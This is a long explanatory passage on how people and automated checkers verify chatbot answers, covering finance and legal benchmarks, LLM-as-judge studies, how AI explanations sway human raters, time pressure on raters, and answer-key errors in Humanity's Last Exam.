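The claim in the knee answer is about withdrawing retirement savings. US tax law generally adds a 10% tax to withdrawals before age 59½, and the IRS explains the exceptions in its guidance on early withdrawals. The exception for medical bills covers only unreimbursed costs above 7.5% of the person's adjusted gross income, which is income after certain deductions.

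Suppose that the person has an adjusted gross income of $60,000, including the withdrawal, and takes out $10,000 to pay $10,000 in medical bills:

- The first 7.5% of income, or $4,500, gets no exemption.
- The remaining $5,500 of the withdrawal is exempt.
- The penalty is 10% of $4,500, or $450.

The checker should therefore mark as refuted the claim that such withdrawals escape the penalty. A tax specialist would also ask whether another exception applies, and might add that ordinary income tax may still be due on the whole withdrawal.

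Whether the person should withdraw the money depends on their other savings, the cost of borrowing and how close they are to retirement. A professional therefore can't label the chatbot's recommendation true or false from the tax rule alone, but can check the facts behind it and whether the chatbot asked about these circumstances.

### FinanceBench

*FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 10,231 questions covering 40 companies with shares traded in the US. Each question comes with an answer, the passage needed to verify it and a page number in a company filing. This makes the answers easy to check and saves a lot of reading, since the filings behind the public sample average about 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026).

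The team recruited 20 annotators with finance experience, many of them treasury analysts, junior analysts or finance MBAs. Five left because their work was poor, and the researchers discarded it. A senior analyst checked 10% to 20% of each person's cases every week.

Two of the annotators extracted about 4,600 figures from financial statements, and a program turned these into 7,983 questions. This uses expert time efficiently, but one misread figure could make several answers wrong.

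Islam and colleagues then reviewed 2,400 AI answers by hand, covering 150 questions and 16 combinations of model and setup. GPT-4-Turbo with a search system answered incorrectly or refused in 81% of cases. That figure is out of date because the models are several generations old. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models failed about 60% of the tasks in FinanceQA, a 2025 benchmark based on analysts' work. The tasks differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress. Patronus AI, the company that published FinanceBench, sells licences to the full dataset and so benefits if customers think models need more testing.

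The evidence can also disappear. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found 9 of the 150 public questions unusable because their source documents were broken or missing. A project should save a copy of each document instead of only a link to it.

### PRBench

*PRBench*, by Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI (2025), is a benchmark of 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, with open questions that no single page can settle. Scale AI sells expert labelling, so it has an interest in showing that models still need it.

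The 182 professionals who created the tasks worked only on topics within their expertise. The legal contributors had law degrees. Those in finance had a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. As in the physicians' benchmarks, they wrote scoring criteria for each task. They wrote 19,356 criteria in total, with weights from −10 to +10. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and a program checked the form of the criteria. An independent expert then judged whether each criterion was justified.

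These independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. At that rate, another expert would dispute about one criterion in the average task, which has between 17 and 18. Accepting a criterion that a colleague has written is easier than arriving at the same one independently, so the figure doesn't show that two experts would write similar lists.

Agreement was lower when experts used the criteria to grade answers. Two experts graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.589. This is higher than the rough estimate of 0.36 for HealthBench's physicians, but the tasks and criteria were different. Professionals often disagreed about whether an answer met the criteria, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

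One finance task is to explain how to keep a bank's liquidity above the legal minimum during a bond market shock. An answer earns 10 points for the correct formula and another 10 for at least three numerical warning signs. A generalist could compare the formula with a reference and count the warning signs. It is harder to judge whether the chosen thresholds make sense for this bank, and an answer could earn the points without showing that they do.

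The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, but only 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. Each score is the share of available points a model earned after deductions, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of its claims were false. Models have improved since 2025, so the scores are probably out of date. Akyürek and colleagues report that models were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at being accurate and showing how they reached their conclusions. Showing the reasoning matters because a checker can't easily recompute a figure without the inputs and the method.

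### What a document can expose

Law and finance differ in how many errors a checker can expose by looking up a document:

| | Looking up a document is usually enough | Professional judgement is usually necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Invented cases, mismatched names, altered quotations | Misread holdings, rules that don't fit the facts, conflicting authorities |
| Finance | Wrong figures, years, units or sums, outdated limits | The wrong measure, a doubtful assumption, unsuitable advice |

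Finance seems to have more errors of the first kind. Islam and colleagues classified 8,908 of their questions and found that 94% needed only extraction or calculation, while 6% needed logical reasoning. This is partly because they chose to write clear-cut questions, and PRBench shows that professionals also face many questions without a single answer. But a professional can normally check a claim about a company's revenue for a stated year against the right page of the right filing.

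Legal errors more often go unnoticed even when a rater opens the source. In Magesh and colleagues' study, reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Citing authorities that didn't apply contributed to 23% of Westlaw's and 38% of Lexis+ AI's, and some answers had both problems. A generalist could have opened many of the cited cases and found nothing obviously wrong.

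More documents don't always improve a model's judgement. On PRBench's harder tasks, web search raised the scores of o3 and Grok 4 Fast in both law and finance but lowered those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer. They ran this test only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

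Generalists can therefore do the lookups in both fields, but a project should treat the results differently. If a generalist finds the right figure in the right filing, with the right units, an expert may have little to add. Confirming that a case exists and is quoted accurately is much weaker evidence that a legal claim is true, so a claim that passes both checks should still go to a lawyer when the expected harm from an error justifies the fee.

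## Automated checking before or beside the human rater

A language model with web search can look up a case name, a drug label or a contribution limit much more cheaply than a person can. Developers use these automated checkers to replace raters, sort claims before raters see them, or assist raters while they work.

### How an automated checker works

A typical checker has four steps. For the filing deadline in the knee answer, they would be:

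1. Extract the claim from the answer and reword it so that it makes sense alone.
2. Search the web, for instance for "workers' compensation filing deadline".
3. Compare the claim with the pages or excerpts that the search returns.
4. Return a verdict, or abstain if the evidence doesn't settle the claim.

The checker should abstain here, but like a hurried rater, it may accept the first page that gives a two-year limit.

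Google DeepMind published SAFE, an early and influential checker, in 2024. It splits a long answer into single facts, sends several queries to Google Search for each one, and counts the supported and unsupported facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two mistakes SAFE made because it reads the short excerpts on the results page instead of the pages themselves. It marked as unsupported the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia article support it. Repetitive excerpts also led it to conclude that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The researchers chose these examples to promote their own checker, which agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did.

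Other researchers have replaced parts of SAFE with cheaper ones. *FactAlign* (2024) used a search of Wikipedia instead of Google Search. Its counts of supported facts per answer still correlated closely with SAFE's (0.93), and its counts of unsupported facts somewhat less closely (0.82). These correlations compare only the counts, so both versions could find three unsupported facts in an answer but disagree about which three.

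### Why agreement with crowd raters is not enough

Google DeepMind compared the verdicts of SAFE, an automated fact-checker, with those of crowd raters and re-examined a sample of the disagreements. This is a sensible test for everyday facts, because a careful person can usually work out who was right. But it misses any mistakes that SAFE and the raters share, which makes it a poor test for specialist claims.

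Suppose that 200 of 1,000 medical claims are false, and that 80 of those 200 can be recognised as false only by a clinician. An automated checker catches the other 120, crowd raters catch 60 of those 120, and neither flags a true claim. The checker and the raters then agree on 94% of the claims, and the checker is right in every disagreement. It still misses the 80 false claims that needed a clinician, which are 40% of all the false claims.

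The same problem limits OpenAI's comparison of its GPT-5 grader with human raters, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. To address it, OpenAI would have needed specialists to review a sample of the claims on which the grader and the raters agreed.

As with an expert's audit, false alarms can distort a grader's figures. In OpenAI's 2025 chart of ordinary ChatGPT use, the grader marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of the older o3 model's claims as incorrect. If the grader detects 80% of false claims and never flags a true one, the real error rates are 5.6% and 15.9%, so o3's rate is about three times as high. If it also wrongly flags 4% of true claims, the real rates are about 0.7% and 11.4%, and o3's is about 17 times as high. The 80% and 4% are assumptions, and we can't tell from an agreement rate of 75% whether they are realistic.

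Another approach is to ask questions that already have an answer key. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. A grader that only compares answers with a key is easier to validate than one that searches the web. But short questions with one right answer are quite unlike a page of medical advice, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how many claims in such advice are false.

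### Six models on the Japanese benchmark

Niwa and colleagues tested six models as checkers on JSFactCheckBench. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the other two were commercial, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5. The models chose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". For the results below, each model received the text of the page that the raters had relied on.

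| Model | All claims | Claims that directly answer the question | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |

All six models were less accurate on the claims that directly answered the question. The gap was statistically significant for three of them: Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. Labels were distributed almost identically in the two groups of claims, so a difference in labels can't explain the gap. The questions came from circulating misinformation, so perhaps the direct answers dealt with the points that people most often get wrong.

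Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy but was the weakest of the best four models on direct answers. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the supplementary claims, which are more numerous. A checker that marked every direct answer as supported would be right 54% of the time, barely worse than Llama-3.1-Swallow.

Finding the evidence was harder for most models than reading it. Niwa and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, a score that gives each of the three labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given only the decisive passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when given excerpts from up to ten candidate pages. A real search would be harder still, because the researchers made sure the excerpts included the decisive passage.

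Showing the open models the user's question and the full answer harmed their verdicts even more. LLM-jp-4, for example, marked 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. The commercial models were much less affected. A project still needs some context, since it may change the verdict, but it could write the relevant facts into the claim and leave out the chatbot's own arguments.

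### What search adds and what it costs

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured how search changes a checker's behaviour. They had GPT-4o write news stories containing deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 claims by hand. GPT-4o judged the claims first from memory, then with up to five search results for each.

| | From memory | With search |
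|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong verdict | 4.7% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

With search, GPT-4o gave 203 more verdicts, but the number of wrong ones rose from 33 to 92, or from about 9% of its verdicts to 16%. Yao and colleagues attributed 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing.

All of the improvement came from false claims. GPT-4o detected 72% of them, up from 39%, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 15%, and it judged about 68% of true claims correctly, down from 87%.

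Three quarters of the claims in the experiment were false, so guessing "false" would usually be right. GPT-4o often guessed when a search returned nothing, and Yao and colleagues suggest that it took the empty list as a sign that the claim was false. In an ordinary set of 1,000 claims with 50 false ones, the same rates would give about 36 correct flags and 138 mistaken ones with search, compared with 19 correct and 23 mistaken from memory.

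GPT-4o is an old model, and the checker saw only excerpts, so newer checkers may well make fewer such mistakes. The experiment is still a good reason to report wrong verdicts and abstentions separately, because a developer who looked only at the share of claims settled would conclude that search had nearly solved the problem.

Obscure claims were the hardest to check. Answering from memory, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, no verdict or faulty reasoning for 80% of the claims in local stories and 39% of those in national ones. Claims about a state's filing deadline or a minor court ruling may be closer in difficulty to the local claims.

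### Language models as judges of medical answers

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested automated judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five language models and local clinicians had written the answers. Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years of experience scored the answers to 524 questions on eleven criteria, each from 1 to 5. They scored independently, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Five other models, or newer versions of the same ones, scored the answers using the same criteria.

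Even the most expensive model judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, cost about $0.12 per answer, while a clinician received about $9.17. Pairs of models also agreed with each other more than pairs of clinicians did (an average kappa of 0.53 against 0.32), and repeated runs of the same model agreed almost completely. But agreement across the whole group (Krippendorff's alpha) was slightly higher for the clinicians (0.55 against 0.50), because some models were much stricter or more lenient than others.

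Williams and colleagues counted a model judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very probably within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, and no other model met it on more than three. GPT-5 was usually too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually too lenient.

Combining the judges into a "jury" helped only a little. A simple average of the five models matched the clinicians on one criterion. The best jury matched them on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

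Even a match shows only that a judge's scores were right on average. The judge could still have given high scores to the wrong answers. Agreement between individual models and individual clinicians was low, with an average kappa of 0.22.

Some of the failures would be hard to notice without local clinicians. Almost every model gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw bias in some of those answers. Claude and Gemini also favoured longer answers much more than the clinicians did, although they were instructed not to. The clinicians were also biased, towards answers written by people. They were medical generalists who had reached a compromise, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

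Automated grading looks better on OpenAI's HealthBench. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria that OpenAI tested. HealthBench's specific criteria leave less to judgement than a score from 1 to 5 for "logical reasoning". Models generally seem to do well on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked GPT-5.1's work on tasks such as extracting the final diagnosis from a text, and found precision and recall of at least 95%.

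*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, but also large differences between tasks, criteria and models. High agreement can mislead if nearly all answers deserve the same label. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a study in which raw agreement on medical safety ranged from 68% to 99%. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time without detecting any of the unsafe answers.

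*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends validating a model judge's scores against physicians' scores separately for each criterion. A project could then let the model score the criteria on which it has proved reliable and pay clinicians to score the others. This would probably save less than the difference in price suggests, because a clinician still has to read the whole answer to judge whether it could cause harm.

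### How a machine's verdict affects the rater

A machine that can't replace the rater may still help. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT with its verdict, or both. Another group saw one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false.

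| What the worker saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims about as accurately with passages (73%) as with ChatGPT's explanations (74%), and the explanations cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. A generalist who reads a confident explanation of a drug interaction is in the same position.

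Explanations look better on average as the model improves. If a is the share of explanations with the right verdict, accuracy is higher with explanations than with passages when

87a + 35(1 − a) > 79a + 54(1 − a)

People are more accurate with the model's explanations than with passages when the model is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. If a better model were right 95% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would be 84% accurate with its explanations and 78% accurate with passages. But anyone who copied the model's verdicts would be 95% accurate. The point of adding a person is to catch the model's mistakes, and people caught fewer of them with the explanation than with the passages.

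In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found much the same pattern with a stronger checker. Their checker searched the web and was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, while crowd raters averaged 75.1% working alone and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, however, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Letting the raters decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

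Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Showing raters the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71% to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy less when the verdict was right (to 79%), but did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

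The combined system rose from 89.3% to 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw this evidence. Some of the increase may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters without help had improved enough to bring the combined system to 90.3%. By then, showing raters only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and the checker's confidence, did worse than raters with no help. A project should therefore test its assistant again as its raters gain experience.

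Neither study involved specialists, so we don't know whether a clinician would be better at rejecting a bad explanation of a drug interaction or would accept it to save time.

### Raters who use AI themselves

Raters may also use AI without permission. A Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026 describes Mercor, which hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025 to work on projects for large AI companies. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent them from using AI to critique AI. A Mercor spokeswoman said the company has caught some of them doing this. She didn't say how many, and the cases it caught may not be typical.

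A rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict has all the problems of the explanation group in Si and colleagues' experiment, but the project doesn't know about it. It also makes automated checkers look better than they are. Suppose that a checker agrees with honest raters on 75% of claims. If a fifth of the labels secretly come from the same model, measured agreement rises to

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%

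Two raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree with each other, so the project may be paying two people for what is effectively one opinion. High pay doesn't prevent this, since someone on an hourly rate may still want to finish a difficult task quickly. Software that tracks working time can't detect a chatbot on a second device. A project could include some claims that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for raters who make the same mistakes in similar words. Giving raters an approved tool that shows only evidence may also make them less likely to use unapproved ones.

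### Machine first, human first or independent

A project that uses both a checker and a rater has to decide who judges first and what each of them sees.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine first | The rater sees the checker's output before deciding | Saves the most time | The rater repeats the checker's mistakes |
| Human first | The rater records a verdict, then sees the checker's and may revise | Keeps the rater's original opinion | The rater may give in to a wrong verdict, or defend a wrong one |
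| Independent | Neither sees the other's verdict, and someone settles the disagreements | Gives two separate chances to catch an error | Every claim needs a full human check, and shared errors go unnoticed |

None of the experiments above compared all three on the same claims, so the choice depends on indirect evidence and some arithmetic. If 200 of 1,000 claims are false, as before, and the checker detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it accepts 40 false claims. If raters overrule it at the rates in Si and colleagues' experiment, they would catch about 14 of the 40 after reading its explanations and about 22 after reading only the passages.

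If their mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, a generalist with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate would catch 24 of the 40 and disagree with the checker on 200 claims. Sending those 200 to an expert at $15 each would cost $3,000, compared with $15,000 for sending every claim. But if the generalist and the checker find the same claims difficult, both could miss all 40.

In the human-first order, the rater gives a verdict before seeing the automated checker's and can then revise it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. This order takes at least as much of the rater's time as an independent check, but the project can record both of the rater's verdicts and count the changes. If raters abandon correct verdicts as often as they correct wrong ones, the advice isn't helping. The checker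 should give its verdict without access to the rater's, which could influence it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* found that a clinician's input could lead models to worse recommendations as well as better ones.

For low-stakes claims, running the automated checker before the human rater is probably good enough, especially if raters see the checker's evidence but not its verdict. For the ibuprofen claim, having the checker and a generalist rater work independently seems worth the extra time, with a clinician to settle any disagreement. A clinician should also review some of the claims on which the two agree, since both may have missed the warning on the lisinopril label.

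## What speed costs in accuracy

A project that pays for thousands of checks has good reason to limit the time spent on each item. It can set a time limit, pay a fixed sum per task, set hourly targets, or assign fewer raters to each item. All of these raise throughput, but it is less clear how much they reduce accuracy, especially for specialist claims.

### Experiments with a time limit

In the clearest experiment, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 people in the US each judged 32 news headlines, half of them false. About half of the participants had no time limit. The others had six seconds per headline and lost their bonus for any late answer. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it.

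Three points is a small loss, but the time limit was mild. In a pilot without a limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds, so many people would have finished in time anyway.

The average also understates the increase in missed errors. Sultan and colleagues fitted a model that separately estimates how well people tell true headlines from false ones and how inclined they are to call any headline false. The time limit reduced the ability but barely changed the inclination. For a typical participant judging an unfamiliar headline, their estimates imply that the share of false headlines correctly identified fell from about 87% to 82%, while the share of true headlines wrongly called false rose from about 37% to 40%. A rushed participant would therefore miss about a third more false headlines.

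Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited reading time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. They sent 110 people three headlines a day for two weeks, and an AI model had added false information to some of them. On randomly chosen occasions, participants had only seven seconds to read the item, but they always had unlimited time to rate it. The limit raised the perceived accuracy of false news by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and made no significant difference for true news. The gap between the ratings of true and false news shrank by about a quarter. Unlimited time to think didn't make up for rushed reading, so raters who skim a source may misjudge it even if they then deliberate over the verdict.

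Reconsidering a judgment may make it more accurate. Both papers discuss an earlier experiment by Bago and colleagues, in which people judged headlines within seven seconds while doing another mental task, then reconsidered without the time limit or the distraction. Their revised answers were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. The time limit and the distraction were removed together, so their effects can't be separated.

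Slightly longer time limits may do little to improve accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges answered questions about long passages. Some had only the passage, while others also had selected excerpts or arguments for the possible answers. After complaints about the 60-second limit, the researchers raised it to 90 seconds for half of the examples in the next round, and accuracy rose only slightly. They later tried 120 seconds. Extra time helped most when judges had only the passage.

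The passages in the qualifying test were 3,500 words long and would take 14 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the main task used passages of similar length, none of the time limits came close to allowing a full reading. A project that tested limits of 60 and 90 seconds on such a task might wrongly conclude that time hardly matters, because both limits are far too short.

None of these experiments varied how long a clinician, lawyer or financial analyst had to check a claim. The headline experiments also gave people little chance to look anything up. Six seconds is too short for a search, and Sultan and colleagues excluded answers from the untimed group that took more than a minute. If a rater needs to find and read a drug label, a tight limit could lower accuracy by much more than three points, or hardly at all if the rater would not have understood the label anyway.

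### Completion times and late answers

A project that hasn't run its own experiment may look at how long its raters take. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), crowdworkers judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a search. Those who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds per document, scored below 80%. The researchers concluded that a minimum time can filter out people who click at random, but that completion time alone is not enough to judge quality.

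*Much Ado About Time* (2016) reports a similarly weak link between time and accuracy among 674 workers who answered questions about videos. Time spent had a correlation of 0.227 with recall (the share of correct labels that a worker found) and 0.036 with precision (the share of a worker's labels that were correct). Squaring the first figure suggests that time accounted for about 5% of the variation in recall.

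These correlations don't show what would happen if the same people had more time. A slow worker may be careful, distracted or stuck on a difficult item, and a fast one may be careless or very good. Sultan and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the time limit themselves.

Projects that set a time limit must also decide how to treat late responses. In the user study for *HoT* (2025), people had two minutes per question to judge whether an AI answer was correct. The researchers counted late responses as judgments of "incorrect", reasoning that someone who couldn't verify an answer in time probably had little confidence in it. Sultan and colleagues excluded late responses.

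Suppose that raters normally have a 60% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and that they run out of time on a tenth of the claims, true and false alike. The choice of rule changes both rates:

| Rule for late answers | Apparent detection rate | Apparent false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | 10% |
| Record them as false | 64% | 19% |
| Record them as true | 54% | 9% |

If a project records claims as false when raters run out of time, the raters will appear to catch more errors than they did. It would be better to record these claims as unfinished and report how many there were. Leaving them out without saying so can bias the results in the same way as letting raters skip claims.

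### Paying for speed

A rater who receives $1 per claim and spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour. Spending only one minute on each raises that to $60. Payment per task therefore rewards any shortcut that nobody notices. An hourly wage removes this incentive, but a target of 40 claims an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each, can bring the pressure back.

Incentives can make people faster. *Beyond monetary incentives* (2019) compared ordinary paid work with timed contests in which only the top one, five or ten workers won money. The task was to mark and classify names in tweets. Ordinary workers took 9.7 seconds per name, and contestants took about 4.7. But classifying a name in a tweet takes little or no research. Someone who tried to halve the time spent checking a claim about tax law would probably have to skip part of the search.

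Whether working faster helps depends partly on whether the project has a fixed batch of claims. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and that cutting the time per claim from three minutes to 90 seconds lowers a generalist's detection rate from 60% to 45%. This drop is assumed, because no experiment above measured it.

| Time per claim | Hours | False claims caught | Caught per hour | False claims missed |
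|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50 | 120 | 2.4 | 80 |
| 90 seconds | 25 | 90 | 3.6 | 110 |

The faster generalist catches more false claims per hour, so a team that monitors a chatbot and can never check every answer might reasonably prefer that rater. On a fixed batch, using the faster rater saves 25 hours, or $500 at $20 an hour, but lets 30 more false claims through. The saving is worthwhile only if the average missed error does less than about $17 of harm, and most errors about drugs or filing deadlines do much more.

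A project can also pay for correct answers. Sultan and colleagues paid £2.50 for taking part and £0.05 for every correct answer. The bonus averaged £1.14, nearly a third of a participant's earnings. A rating project could pay such a bonus only on claims that experts had already checked, mixed in with the others. If the checked claims were all easy, raters would have little reason to spend more time on difficult ones.

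### More raters on each item

The time saved by a limit can also be used to add raters. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) tested limits on how long crowdworkers could view an image before classifying it, and found that combining several workers' labels made up for the lost accuracy. This may work for images because people who glance at the same picture can notice different things, but it is less likely to make up for a lack of legal training when several raters skim a statute.

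The rule for combining the labels matters as much as the number of raters. The figures below assume that three raters make their mistakes independently:

| One rater's detection rate | Majority of three | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 94% |
| 40% | 35% | 78% |

With a majority vote, three raters who each catch 60% of false claims do only slightly better than one, at three times the cost. The main benefit is fewer false alarms, which fall from 10% to about 3%. If a time limit pushes each rater's detection rate below 50%, to 40% for example, the majority catches fewer false claims than a single rater would, because most raters miss a typical error and outvote the one who saw it.

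Acting on a single flag catches far more errors in both rows, but about 27% of true claims would get at least one mistaken flag. A flag should therefore lead to a second check instead of deciding the label.

### The review of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also make mistakes when they have little time, and the best-known example is the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from very difficult questions that academics and other specialists submitted (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The final version has 2,500 questions.

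Each submission first went to several leading AI models. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. In the first round, reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question that passed one to three reviews, spending about three to five minutes on each review. The organisers and reviewers chose the final questions in a second round.

Under the instructions, reviewers mainly had to judge whether a question followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify the full accuracy of an answer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. This was a practical way to handle thousands of submissions, but an expert could approve a question without establishing that its answer was right.

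In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI tools for science, estimated that about 29% of HLE's biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The estimate covers only these two subjects. A conflict with published papers is a strong reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the papers may be wrong.

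Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper, putting the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count against a question. A good part of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many experts had to object. It isn't obvious which rule is better, because a lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the relevant research or the only one who misread the question.

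The benchmark's creators had started looking for errors before FutureHouse published its estimate. About a month after the launch, Scale AI announced rewards for reporting significant errors, but not minor typos. Phan and colleagues later announced HLE-Rolling, a version they planned to keep updating.

A team at Alibaba made a more thorough correction in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts checked the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and AI models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts used both kinds of evidence to reach a decision. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections before a final review.

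| Result | Questions | Share of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some revisions concerned the wording, the notation or the written solution, and Zhai and colleagues accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity. The 73% figure is therefore not the share of original answers that were false.

Eight AI models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly changed, these ranges would mean that between 18% and 33% of the questions had such an error. This calculation is very rough, but its range includes FutureHouse's estimate.

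Some of the improvement may be circular, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but if they gave those answers too much weight, their corrections would have moved the answer key towards the answers models already produce. Alibaba also develops language models, so it has an interest in how such models score.

### Time limits and question design

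The case doesn't measure the five-minute rule's effect on accuracy, although the rule plausibly explains how wrong answers got through. No second group of reviewers had an hour for the same questions under otherwise identical conditions, and the later checks used different reviewers, tools and standards. The rule also allowed reviewers to leave an answer unverified, so reviewers with more time and the same permission might have approved many of the same questions.

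The way the organisers selected questions could have produced a high error rate even before review. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail whenever the answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose that specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. If all 50 pass the filter, but only 15% of the 950 sound questions do, then

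50 / (50 + 0.15 × 950) ≈ 26%

of the surviving questions will have a wrong answer. The submitters made few mistakes in this example, and the filter concentrated them.

HLE's $500,000 prize pool for the best questions may have made this worse, because it gave people a reason to write questions that were obscure as well as difficult. Obscure answers are harder for reviewers to check, however much time they have.

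A question can also be faulty without its official answer being false. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 144 of HLE's physics questions by hand for a study of reasoning and found some with more than one defensible answer. One question asks about metal fatigue, the weakening of a material under repeated stress, without giving the maximum number of stress cycles. The answer key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A reviewer who knew only the 10 million convention could have spent an hour confirming the official answer without noticing the problem. The question writer could fix it by adding the number of cycles.

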